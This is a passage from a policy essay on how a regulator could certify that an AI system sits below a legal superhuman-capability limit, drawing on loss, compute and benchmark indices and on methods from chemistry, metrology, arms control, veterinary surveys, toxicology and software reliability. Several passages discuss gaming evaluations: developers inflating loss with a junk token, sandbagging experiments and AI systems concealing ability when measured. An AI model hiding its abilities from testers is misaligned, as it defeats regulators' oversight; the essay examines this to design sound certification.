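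Models with similar loss can differ even more in capability when they come from different years. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. Epoch AI's index scores them at 126 and 153, which by its formula correspond to expected ARC-AGI scores of about 2% and 84%. A loss limit that regulators had set based on GPT-4's abilities would also have allowed GPT-5.2. Loss also doesn't measure any gains after testing from better tools or larger computing budgets.

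The two kinds of measure also gave different results for 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found no break in Epoch AI's index or METR's own to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. In a research note, three METR staff suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning. That would let a model improve on benchmarks while its loss hardly changes, or the reverse. METR presents this as a hypothesis, but if it is right, a regulator would need to limit both how well a model predicts text and how well it uses additional output.

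The other two drawbacks Kaplan identifies, according to oaoage, concern how companies would respond to a limit. They could change the number by adjusting the training data or the test format, or they could shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might be more dangerous. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general ability, skill at evading monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

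One clear advantage of loss under a law that bans development is that developers can measure it before a system is finished. Kaplan says it can also be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. An unusually low loss could therefore be a good reason for an inspection, but an ordinary loss would be a poor reason to certify a system.

### Changing the loss without changing the ability

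A model's loss per token depends on how its developer divides text into tokens, so equally good predictions can have different losses per token. Suppose a model gives the word "unlawful" a 25% chance of coming next. If the word is one token, its loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. If the developer splits it into "un" and "lawful", and the model gives each part a 50% chance, the total loss is still 1.39 but the average per token is 0.69.

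Manheim objects that differences in tokenization would distort a common limit on loss per token. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that they hadn't made a specific proposal and that the adjustment isn't hard. They are right that the adjustment is easy, since a tester can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. But every company would also have to use the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare only how fast their losses fall. OpenAI's own curve may also need a correction since, as Mowshowitz notes, the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

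A regulator could solve both problems by testing every model on the same secret text and counting characters. Deliberate manipulation would be harder to prevent. Developers normally want a low loss, but a limit would give them a reason to raise it. A developer could make a model assign 10% of its probability to a meaningless token at every step. The probability of every real token would then fall by a tenth, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to the loss. A model at 0.65 would measure about 0.76 and appear well short of Pachocki's window. It would still rank the real tokens in the same order, so it could write the same answers.

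An inspector would probably notice such a crude trick, but subtler ones are possible. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman writes that it is surely easy to raise loss while barely harming the abilities that matter. Manheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, but agrees that a developer could easily raise it deliberately on a given dataset. Some further training on ordinary text might reveal the model's real loss, much as training on examples restored the altered models in the sandbagging experiments.

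### Why compute limits weaken

Training compute is harder to disguise, because using a lot of it takes many chips and much electricity. A company can also estimate it before training starts. But models trained with the same amount of compute keep getting more capable. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. A law that applied only to models above 10^26 would have missed most of these models.

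The faster algorithms and data improve, the sooner a compute limit becomes outdated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and less than 10^25 after about 15 months.

Other evidence suggests a much slower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. The newest data reduced the compute needed to reach the same ability by a factor of 12, and the newest methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or a little less than twofold a year. At that rate, reducing the required compute by a factor of ten would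 take more than three and a half years.

The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing. Patel and Han studied only pretraining, used at most 10^19 operations, scored the models on fairly easy questions and had no access to companies' private methods. A regulator could try to keep a compute limit up to date by lowering it every year, but would have to choose between halving it and dividing it by six each time. Lowering it too slowly would let prohibited systems pass, while lowering it too fast would soon prohibit ordinary models nowhere near human level.

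Compute would work better as a reason to exempt very small models. Suppose direct tests had shown that the best systems trained with 10^26 operations were still below the superhuman line. A new model trained with 10^21 operations would need a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency to match them, which would take more than six years even if efficiency improved sixfold every year. The regulator could reasonably exempt such models and review the exemption every year. The exemption would need to exclude models trained on a larger model's answers, because much of the compute behind their abilities went into the larger model.

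Stein-Perlman prefers to cap the total compute available to AI companies, because if a rule limits only individual models, companies can keep improving their algorithms and have much better ones ready when the limit rises. Kaplan thinks compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cap on total compute might well delay superhuman AI, but an official couldn't use it to show that a particular system is below superhuman level.

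### What a composite score leaves out

The ECI avoids the main weakness of loss and compute because benchmark scores include the gains from reinforcement learning. It also has no maximum score. Epoch AI designed it to compare models over periods long enough for individual benchmarks to saturate, and it does this well as long as new benchmarks are added.

Epoch AI's composite index can't measure capability beyond the range of the benchmarks that go into it. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%. A system that scored above 90% on every benchmark would get no index value, so the regulator would have no estimate for the systems that matter most. The index is also uncertain for models that get one. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a value of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is 6.5 points wide, which is nearly half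 a year of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

A general score can also hide an ability that is far above the rest. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their field. Smaller differences between abilities are common in general-purpose models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude have been better at programming than expected from their general score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found evidence that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Under a ban on systems that reach human level in any one domain, a low general score would therefore be weak evidence that a system is lawful.

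A model's score can also change after the test, because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together when it adds models and benchmarks. An unchanged system could therefore move from just below a legal limit to above it. The regulator could prevent this by freezing the data and the calculation on the date of the certificate, but would then need a way to score later systems on the old scale.

### Scales without equal units

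Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that none of these measures has equal units. Nobody has shown that one point on a capability scale is always the same increase in ability, in the way that one degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. Lewis gives the example of a mathematics test on which one person gets six out of ten questions right and another gets four. The first person is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50% better.

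METR's time horizons illustrate the problem. If each additional hour represented an equal gain in ability, the step from Opus 4.5 (5.3 hours) to Opus 4.6 (12 hours) would be larger than all the progress in AI before Opus 4.5. Progress looks steadier on a logarithmic scale, but Lewis sees no independent reason to think that scale is the true one.

The curve in the ECI's formula sets its units, so a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the scores just as well but give different distances between models. The formula also assumes that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark, which Lewis considers dubious. Loss has a similar problem, since a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 may correspond to a much smaller or much larger gain in ability than a fall from 0.80 to 0.70. Past falls are therefore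 a poor guide to what will happen in Pachocki's window.

This matters less for a certificate than for measuring progress. To decide that a system is below the line, a regulator only needs to know which of the two is higher, and Lewis accepts that better scores usually indicate greater ability. But the argument does undermine any fixed margin, such as requiring systems to score ten points below the line, because nobody knows whether ten points at 130 represent as much ability as ten points at 160.

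### Where people fall on these scales

Even a reliable ranking of AI systems can't be used to certify that a system is below superhuman level unless we know where humans rank in it. Nobody has yet established where human performance falls on any of these scales in a form that a law could use.

The formula's definition of training compute doesn't apply to people. People can guess the next token, but even small, early language models do it better, so a threshold for superhuman level based on human loss would fall below systems that can barely hold a conversation. Pachocki's window comes from extrapolating OpenAI's recent progress and has no connection to human performance.

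The index looks more promising because people can take many of the same tests, and researchers have added human scores to rebuilt versions of it. But no single number can rank people and models correctly on both visual puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Most people do very well on the puzzles and close to chance on the science questions, while many models do the opposite. Separate scales for different skills fit the scores better, but there is so little human data that people's positions on them depend partly on the researchers' assumptions.

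A regulator could instead find a system that direct tests show to be exactly at human level, and use its loss, compute or index score as the limit. That would require direct tests that still work at human level, and someone would first have to build a system that the law may prohibit. Whenever training methods improved, the regulator would need a new reference system to update the loss and compute limits.

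## How other fields certify that something is below a limit

Officials in other fields regularly certify that something is below a limit, for example that drinking water contains less lead than the law allows, or that a herd of cattle is free of a disease. They have had decades to work out what a negative result means and how much caution it calls for. Their methods depend on assumptions about what they test, and AI systems meet some of these assumptions much better than others.

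### Chemistry: what "not detected" means

A chemist testing water for traces of a poison first measures a *blank*, a sample that contains none. The instrument still gives a reading because of background noise, and the reading varies each time. In 1968 the chemist Lloyd Currie worked out how strong a signal must be before a laboratory can report a detection. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, an account by the US standards agency, describes how Currie applied eight common definitions of "detection limit" to the same radioactivity measurement and got results that differed by a factor of nearly 1,000.

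Let σ be the standard deviation of the blank's readings, and suppose the laboratory knows their average well. Currie's rules are then:

- **Decision limit: 1.645σ above the blank's average.** The laboratory reports a detection if the reading is higher than this. A blank exceeds it 5% of the time.
- **Detection limit: 3.29σ.** A sample whose true signal is this strong exceeds the decision limit 95% of the time.

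If the laboratory measures the blank only once alongside each sample, the limits rise to 2.33σ and 4.65σ.

In Currie's example, the background alone produces about 200 counts in ten minutes, so σ is √200, or about 14. The decision limit is 23 extra counts and the detection limit is 47. The laboratory will report "not detected" half the time for a sample that really adds 23 counts. "Not detected" therefore means that the sample probably adds fewer than 47 counts, though it may still add some.

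A chemist can state a method's detection limit before seeing the sample. If that limit is above the legal limit for a contaminant in drinking water, the laboratory can't show that the water meets the standard. A regulator should likewise require an AI test's detection limit in advance, stated as the weakest ability that the test would detect 95% of the time. Otherwise developers will prefer insensitive tests because they detect the least.

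Some AI tests have a good blank, meaning a known score for a system without the ability being tested. On 200 questions with four options each, a system that guesses every answer gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. By Currie's reasoning, a score of 61 or more counts as a detection, and the test reliably detects only systems that average about 71 or more. A system that knows 14% of the answers and guesses the rest would average 71, so it is only just detectable.

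Most abilities have no such blank. A tester could use an old, weak model as the blank in a test of persuasion, but would learn little from its scores about the noise in a strong model's scores, because that noise depends on prompts, tools and computing time. Currie assumed that the noise stays the same when a signal is present.

The method works best when luck can't produce a success, as with a proof of a hard theorem. When the background is exactly zero, a single count is a detection, and Currie's detection limit is 3.00 counts. The same 3 appears in the rule that *n* straight failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 3/*n*.

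### Metrology: a guard band below the limit

Currie's decision limit separates something from nothing. A ban on superhuman AI has a limit well above nothing, which makes certification more like checking that waste water contains at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. Metrologists, who study measurement, handle this with a *guard band*, a strip just inside the limit in which they refuse to pass a sample. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for accrediting laboratories, defines its width as

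*w* = tolerance limit − acceptance limit

The tolerance limit is the legal one, and the acceptance limit is the highest reading that passes. Laboratories usually set *w* as a multiple of the *expanded uncertainty* *U*, which is about two standard deviations of measurement error. If *U* is 2 nanograms per litre, the rules for the waste water are:

| Guard band | Highest reading that passes | Risk that a sample with that reading is over the limit |
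|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 50% |
| 0.83*U* | 8.3 | 5% |
| *U* | 8 | 2.5% |
| 1.5*U* | 7 | 0.16% |
| 3*U* | 4 | less than one in a million |

Under this rule, more precise measurement makes it easier to pass. If a cheaper laboratory has an uncertainty of 5 instead of 2, a guard band of *U* means that the water must measure below 5 to pass. A factory with clean water therefore has a reason to pay for the better laboratory. AI developers would have the same reason to help build precise tests.

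ILAC also gives examples of guard bands on the other side of the limit. Anti-doping laboratories add 1.645 standard uncertainties to the threshold before they report a violation, because they most want to avoid false accusations. The Sanders–Casar bill has both a licensing process and criminal penalties, so it would need a guard band on each side of the human-level limit. For results that fall within these bands, ILAC offers the verdicts "conditional pass" and "conditional fail", which an AI regulator could use to order more testing.

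Laboratories and customers have to agree on the rule before anyone measures, because the same reading can pass with a narrow guard band and fail with a wide one. They also have to decide whether to limit the average risk of a wrong pass across many instruments or the risk for each instrument. A rule that keeps the average at 2% can still pass an instrument whose own risk is nearly 50%, because the average stays low when few instruments are close to the limit. AI developers would probably aim for just below the limit, since more capable systems sell better, so the regulator should limit the risk for each system.

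OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the international guide behind these rules, permits their use only if the item has a single measurable property with essentially one true value and the laboratory has corrected every significant systematic error it recognises.

A system's hacking ability has no single true value until its configuration is fixed, including the token budget. Certifying a stated configuration largely solves that problem. The elicitation gap is much harder to deal with because it is a systematic error, and a guard band that testers calculate from the scatter of repeated runs doesn't account for it.

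### Arms control: 150 kilotons, measured from far away

The dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty shows how a systematic error can affect a certificate. In the 1974 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons. Each side had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the Reagan administration rejected the treaty over concerns about verification. The administration also told Congress that some Soviet tests had likely violated it.

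*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1988), a study for Congress, explains why Soviet explosions looked larger than American ones of the same yield. Seismologists had worked out the relationship between yield and seismic magnitude from American and French explosions, and calibrated it for the test site in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy, while the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid and transmits waves strongly. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) concluded that failure to allow for this difference had led to incorrect claims of Soviet cheating.

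The estimates also had random errors. Officials often described them as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that the true yield was between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. At that accuracy, an inspector would need an estimate below 84 kilotons to be 95% confident that a test was below 150 kilotons. If the estimates were accurate to a factor of 1.3, an estimate of 120 kilotons would be low enough.

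Combining independent methods reduces random error. In the Office of Technology Assessment's example, three methods that are each accurate to a factor of two are accurate to a factor of 1.5 when combined. But if all three rely on Nevada's geology, they share a bias that averaging won't remove.

About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many came out above the limit. This is the expected result if both countries tested close to the limit but stayed within it, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will measure above it.

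Some experts still thought remote seismology was too inaccurate. *Science* magazine's *Test ban compliance* describes CORRTEX, the alternative the Americans favoured. Technicians lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. The speed of the crushing gives the yield to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismology could do about as well if each country calibrated its test site by setting off explosions of known yield. The two governments eventually used both methods. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says joint experiments at the test sites led to ratification in December 1990.

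AI testers often use a scale calibrated elsewhere. A medical examination works for students because generations who passed it went on to treat patients competently. An AI system can pass the same examination without being able to run a clinic, so the score overstates its ability and may lead to a false refusal of certification. The score can also understate ability. A system that fails because it misreads the diagrams may be an excellent diagnostician when a nurse describes them.

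The Office of Technology Assessment also argued that a country can't take advantage of random error in measuring nuclear tests, because it can't predict how the error will affect the measurement of a particular explosion. Each illegal test would raise the chance that at least one would look like an obvious violation. AI developers are in a better position to cheat, because they can rehearse a known test in private and submit whichever version of a system scored lowest. Keeping the tasks secret and allowing only one official attempt would restore some of the protection against cheating.

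### Animal health: a test that finds the ability half the time

Veterinarians who certify that a region is free of a disease can rarely test every animal. They choose a *design prevalence* *P*, the lowest share of infected animals that the survey must be able to catch. They also need the test's *sensitivity* *S*, the chance that it detects an infected animal. A randomly chosen animal then has a probability of *P* × *S* of being infected and testing positive. From AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance*, the chance that a survey of *n* animals misses the disease is

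(1 − *P* × *S*)^*n*

For an AI test, the animals become tasks that the tester draws at random from a large pool. An "infected" task is one that the system could do under the best conditions, and *S* is the chance that the tester's set-up brings the ability out. Suppose it does so only half the time, and the regulator wants 95% confidence that the system can do fewer than 1% of the tasks. The number of failures needed is

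*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 598

A perfect test would need 299. A tester who forgot about sensitivity and stopped at 299 would have a 22% chance of missing the ability but would believe the chance was 5%.

This assumes that the set-up's misses are independent from one task to the next. If a single fault instead has an even chance of hiding the ability in every trial, the probability of missing the ability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99^*n*, which can never fall below 50%:

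| Failures in a row | Chance of missing the ability, if detection varies from task to task | The same, if detection succeeds or fails for the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 22% | 52% |
| 598 | 5% | 50% |
| 2,995 | less than one in a million | 50% |

If a tester tries five set-ups on 299 tasks each, and each set-up independently has an even chance of working, the chance that all five miss the ability is about 4%.

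AusVet also shows how to combine a survey with earlier suspicion:

probability of freedom = (1 − prior) / (1 − prior × survey sensitivity)

The prior is the probability of disease before the survey. If it is 50%, a clean survey with 95% sensitivity raises the probability of freedom from disease to 95%. If the real sensitivity is 48%, as in the top right of the table, a clean survey raises it to only 66%. Veterinarians can then use the updated probability of disease as the prior for the next survey. A regulator could combine evidence from several testing teams in the same way.

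Cameron and Baldock (1998) write in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* that most earlier surveys had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both, and that these assumptions are "virtually always invalid". In such surveys, "freedom from disease" means a prevalence below the design value, according to the documentation for epiR, a software package used for them. Showing that no animal has the disease would require a perfect test on every animal.

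The US agriculture department's animal health service, APHIS, warns that retesting positive results to protect farmers from false alarms also discards some true positives. If an infected animal must test positive on two independent tests, each with a sensitivity of 90%, the overall sensitivity is 81%. Similarly, counting an AI system's success only if the system can repeat it reduces false positives but can miss real capabilities.

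These surveys are more trustworthy than their AI equivalent for two reasons. First, a herd that has had a contagious infection for months probably has more than one case, which justifies a design prevalence well above zero, whereas an AI system can have an isolated ability indefinitely. Second, veterinarians can measure a test's sensitivity on animals known to be infected. The closest AI equivalent is the sandbagging experiments, in which researchers hid the abilities themselves.

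### Toxicology: dividing by a hundred

Guard bands allow for errors in the measurement. Toxicologists also have to allow for differences between the animals they test and the people who will be exposed, because they can't give people rising doses of a pesticide until someone falls ill. They give it to animals, find the highest dose at which they see no harm, and divide that dose by 100. One factor of ten is there because people may be more sensitive than the test animals, and the other because some people are more sensitive than most. If the highest dose at which rats show no harm is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the acceptable dose for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day.

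Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration argued for this hundredfold safety factor in 1954. Later toxicologists divided each of its two factors of ten into one part for how the body absorbs and clears a chemical and another for how strongly its tissues react. Good data on a particular chemical can then replace part of the default.

Some critics think that multiplying two cautious factors is excessive. Suppose each factor of ten covers 95% of cases, and the two differences are independent and follow bell curves centered on zero on a logarithmic scale. Together the factors cover 99% of cases, which may be more protection than intended. Other critics think 100 is too small, especially for infants and for people exposed to several chemicals at once. Since 1996, US law has required a further factor of ten to protect children from pesticides in food, unless reliable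 data show that a different margin is safe.

A more damaging criticism for anyone who wants to copy the method is that the starting dose depends on a failure to see harm, so a small study tends to produce a higher "safe" dose than a large one. If none of ten animals falls ill, the dose could still harm up to 26% of such animals. Many toxicologists now prefer to estimate the dose that harms a set share of animals, such as 10%, and start from the lower end of its margin of error. Companies then gain from running larger studies, because these narrow the margin.

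An AI regulator could use one factor for the elicitation gap and another for post-test gains, and would at least have to state a number for each. But toxicologists can check their factors against decades of data on chemicals with results from both animals and people. Users also keep finding better ways to use an AI system after it is tested, while a chemical doesn't become more poisonous after the study. Raising the token budget alone lengthened the best models' hacking horizon sevenfold, which would use up most of a factor of ten before counting any gains from added tools.

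Factors of this kind also make sense only for quantities such as hours or dollars, not for scores on a scale like Epoch AI's index.

### Safety-critical software: one failure in a billion hours

Sometimes a limit is too low for any practical amount of testing to verify. Aviation rules commonly require that a catastrophic failure occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this requirement reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

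Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to test a similar requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would average ten billion hours between failures, so a tester would have to run one copy for over a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see one failure. A single failure is also poor evidence, and waiting for three would take those 10,000 copies 342 years.

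Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion from the opposite direction. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Testers must see a billion hours without failure before they can give even odds of a billion more. The tests must also resemble real use.

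Both papers look for ways around this and find none that is good enough:

- **Fixing faults as they appear.** The large faults show up first, so each later repair takes longer to find and improves the program less. In one study of large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.
- **Several versions by different teams.** If three versions fail independently, they will rarely fail together. In an experiment with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are simply hard for everyone.
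- **A good record.** If a method of development has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), assuming no earlier knowledge. Eight successes give 90%.

In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but this leaves doubt about whether the simulation and the program that judges the results are completely trustworthy. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because that limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can afford.

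This problem hardly affects a legal test of whether a system succeeds at 1% of some set of tasks, because a few hundred trials can settle that. It matters more for the clause about disempowering humanity, where one success is too many. If a service handles a billion requests a day and one in a billion leads to a disaster, there would be about one disaster a day. Testers could rule out that rate at 95% confidence only if the system failed three billion times in a row. They could run that many short questions because copies of an AI system can work in parallel, but at $1 per attempt they would pay $3 billion. An automatic grader that wrongly reported a success once in a million attempts would also produce 3,000 false alarms for people to check.

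Littlewood and Strigini say that regulators who can't verify a requirement tend to keep it and accept some other, insufficient kind of evidence. By their summary, a standard for aircraft software requires a very low failure probability but accepts evidence such as proof that the developer followed good practice. Some engineers defend this approach, and others want to drop the probabilities, which they say tempt people to fool themselves. Littlewood and Strigini would keep the probabilities and admit how little confidence the evidence supports. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that expensive analyses in support of very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong".

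A department that enforced a ban on superhuman AI could easily fall into the same habit. It would demand proof that a system can't disempower humanity, then certify the system on the basis of a long file about the developer's procedures. It would be more honest for legislators to decide openly how much risk they accept.

### What a regulator could borrow

A regulator could adopt decision rules, guard bands and stated sensitivity now, because none of them requires a new discovery about AI. For example, a certificate could state that a system failed 598 tasks drawn at random from a named pool, that the test set-up brings out a known ability 50% of the time, and that the regulator chose the decision rule before testing began. Anyone who doubted the 50% figure could recalculate the result using 20% instead.

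AI has no equivalent of a standard kilogram or an explosion of known yield, but human experts could partly fill the gap. If the law sets the limit at the level of a typical expert, the regulator can ask typical experts to take the test through the same interface as the system. If most of them fail too, the system's failure doesn't show that it is below the limit. This would check the tasks and the grading, but not whether the prompts and tools bring out everything an AI system can do. Checking that would require AI systems of known ability.

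The noise is also mostly unknown, but regulators could measure some of it. Anti-doping laboratories take part in rounds of outside quality checks, and the World Anti-Doping Agency uses the combined results to set one guard band for all of them. An AI regulator could send the same model to several testing teams, each with its own prompts and software, and base its guard band on how much their scores differ. Mistakes shared by all the teams would stay hidden, as the effect of Nevada's geology did.

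The largest difference between testing an AI system and testing water or weights is that an AI system may react to being measured. Governments also react, and arms control has a partial answer. A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that, with great effort, this was feasible in salt for explosions of up to about 10 kilotons. Virtually all experts agreed that seismologists could monitor larger tests well even if the other side was determined to cheat, so the office could recommend a treaty limit that took muffling into account. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much ability an AI system could hide.

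## What confidence and margin a prohibition could require

Before certifying a system, a regulator has to allow for errors in the scores, ability that the test didn't bring out, and ability that users will add later. The *margin* is how far below the superhuman line a system must score to be certified.

### Adding up the margin

Suppose people and AI systems have scores on the same scale, with the superhuman line at *L* and the applicant's system at *S*. The regulator certifies the system only if

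*L* − *S* > *z* × √(σ_S² + σ_L²) + *E* + *G*

Here σ_S is the standard error of the system's score and σ_L is that of the human baseline. The multiplier *z* sets the confidence level (1.645 for 95%, 2.326 for 99%). *E* is the elicitation gap, and *G* is the post-test gain the regulator expects while the certificate is valid.

The first term is a guard band like those laboratories use when testing waste water. Random errors in the two scores partly cancel, so the rule squares them before adding. The elicitation gap and the post-test gain both make the system stronger than its test score indicates, so the regulator has to add them in full.

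The numbers in this example are invented. The system's score and the human baseline each have an error of 2 points, the elicitation gap is 3 points and the later gain is 4 points.

| | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random error in the two scores | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Elicitation gap | 3 | 3 |
| Post-test gain | 4 | 4 |
| Margin | 11.7 | 13.6 |

If the line is at 160, a system has to score about 148 or less to be certified at 95% confidence.

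An error of 2 points is realistic for a leading system. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 implies a standard error of about 2 points on its public index, and the interval for the older o3 implies about 1. The error tends to grow as systems become too capable for their tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's version of the index, most of that version's benchmarks are below the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which makes the model's score less certain. The margin would therefore widen just as systems approached the line. The error in the human baseline could easily exceed 2 points, since nobody has reliably placed people on such a scale.

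Halving both random errors cuts the 95% margin only from 11.7 points to 9.3, and removing them still leaves 7 points. So a regulator should probably fund better elicitation before better measurement.

The 3 and the 4 are guesses. If their standard errors are 1.5 and 2 points, including these with the others under the square root raises the margin to 13.2.

To pass reliably, a lawful system needs an average score that is below the line by more than the 11.7-point margin. A system whose average is exactly 11.7 points below will pass only half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, its average has to be about 14 points below.

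### The margin in months

Anthropic reported alongside Mythos Preview that its own capability index had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and by 28.8 a year since Claude Opus 4.5. If the invented points were on the same scale, a margin of 11.7 points would equal about nine months of progress by the best systems at the slower rate, or about five months at the faster one. The 99% margin would equal about ten and a half months at the slower rate, or a little under six at the faster one.

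The faster rate depends on when the speed-up began. If it began with Opus 4.6 instead, the index rose by 67.4 points a year and the margin equalled only two months of growth, but that rate depends heavily on a single model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's later estimate that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which is close to the ratio of 28.8 to 15.5.

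These months are a rough measure of what the margin costs users. Once the best systems reach the line, the newest system that can get a certificate will be five to nine months behind them. The months also limit how slowly officials can work. If an examination takes six months and progress continues at the faster rate, a developer's next system could cross the whole margin before the examination of the current one is finished. (The conversion is only approximate, because a point on such an index may not represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale.)

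A ban on development needs a wider margin, because the regulator must forecast the score of a system that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models, but Opus 4.7, announced days later, only 1 point above it. If forecasts have a standard error of 4 points, the 95% margin in the example rises from 11.7 to 15.1.

### Deriving the confidence level from the costs

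Scientists often use 95% confidence by convention. A regulator can do better by comparing the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the system is at or above the line. Certifying it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a false certification. Refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false refusal. Certifying is cheaper when

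*p* < cost of false refusal / (cost of false certification + cost of false refusal)

If a false certification is 19 times as costly as a false refusal, *p* has to be below 1/20, which means 95% confidence.

| Cost of a false certification, relative to a false refusal | Confidence needed | Margin in the example |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 50% | 7.0 |
| 9 times | 90% | 10.6 |
| 19 times | 95% | 11.7 |
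| 99 times | 99% | 13.6 |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 15.7 |

The table assumes that officials had no view about the system before the test. If they did have one, they would have to combine it with the test results, as veterinarians do when they survey a herd for disease.

The margin grows slowly as the stakes rise. Raising them from 9 times to 999 times adds only about 5 points, because large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. In practice, large errors in the elicitation gap are probably more common than that. If there is a 1% chance that the system concealed 20 points of ability during the test, a margin of 15.7 points can't provide 99.9% confidence. At the highest confidence levels, concealment and faulty set-ups matter more than the value of *z*.

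### When one error is irreversible

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a wrongly certified system does $1 billion of harm a month, and a wrongly refused one costs the public $600 million in delayed benefits before a retest clears it. If the system runs only on the company's servers and officials discover the mistake after six months, the harm comes to $6 billion, or ten times the cost of the false refusal. The regulator then needs about 91% confidence and a margin of 10.8 points.

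If the company has published the weights, nobody can withdraw the system. Over 20 years the harm comes to $240 billion, which is 400 times the cost of the false refusal, so the regulator needs 99.75% confidence and a margin of 14.9 points. That margin is too small, because it allows only 4 points for post-test gains, and people can keep improving a published model for all 20 years.

Irreversibility also makes waiting for better evidence more valuable. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a system is unlawful, a false certification costs 19 units, and a permanent false refusal costs 1. Certifying now has an expected cost of 0.76, compared with 0.96 for refusing permanently, so the cost rule favours certifying. But if testers could settle the question in three months, and the delay costs 0.1 units if the system is lawful, the expected cost of waiting is only about 0.1. If the regulator could instead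 certify now and revoke the certificate after three months, an unlawful system might do only a tenth of the damage, for an expected cost of 0.08. At the same 4% risk, certifying at once is therefore slightly better than waiting if the decision is reversible, but much worse if it isn't.

A refusal can also be irreversible if the system is then destroyed. Officials who refuse a system because they are in doubt should have its weights stored securely, not destroyed, so that the refusal can be reversed if a better test shows it was a mistake.

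Some advocates of a ban fear human extinction, and if they treat it as an unlimited harm, the rule never permits a certificate. A legislature that wants certificates has to set a limit on the risk it will accept, preferably for all systems combined. If 20 systems a year are exactly at the line and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance of at least one false certification. Keeping that yearly chance at 5% requires 99.7% confidence for each system, which is again a margin of 14.9 points.

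### Who has to prove what

The required confidence level matters less when a system is far from the superhuman threshold. Near the threshold, whether the system passes depends mostly on who has the burden of proof.

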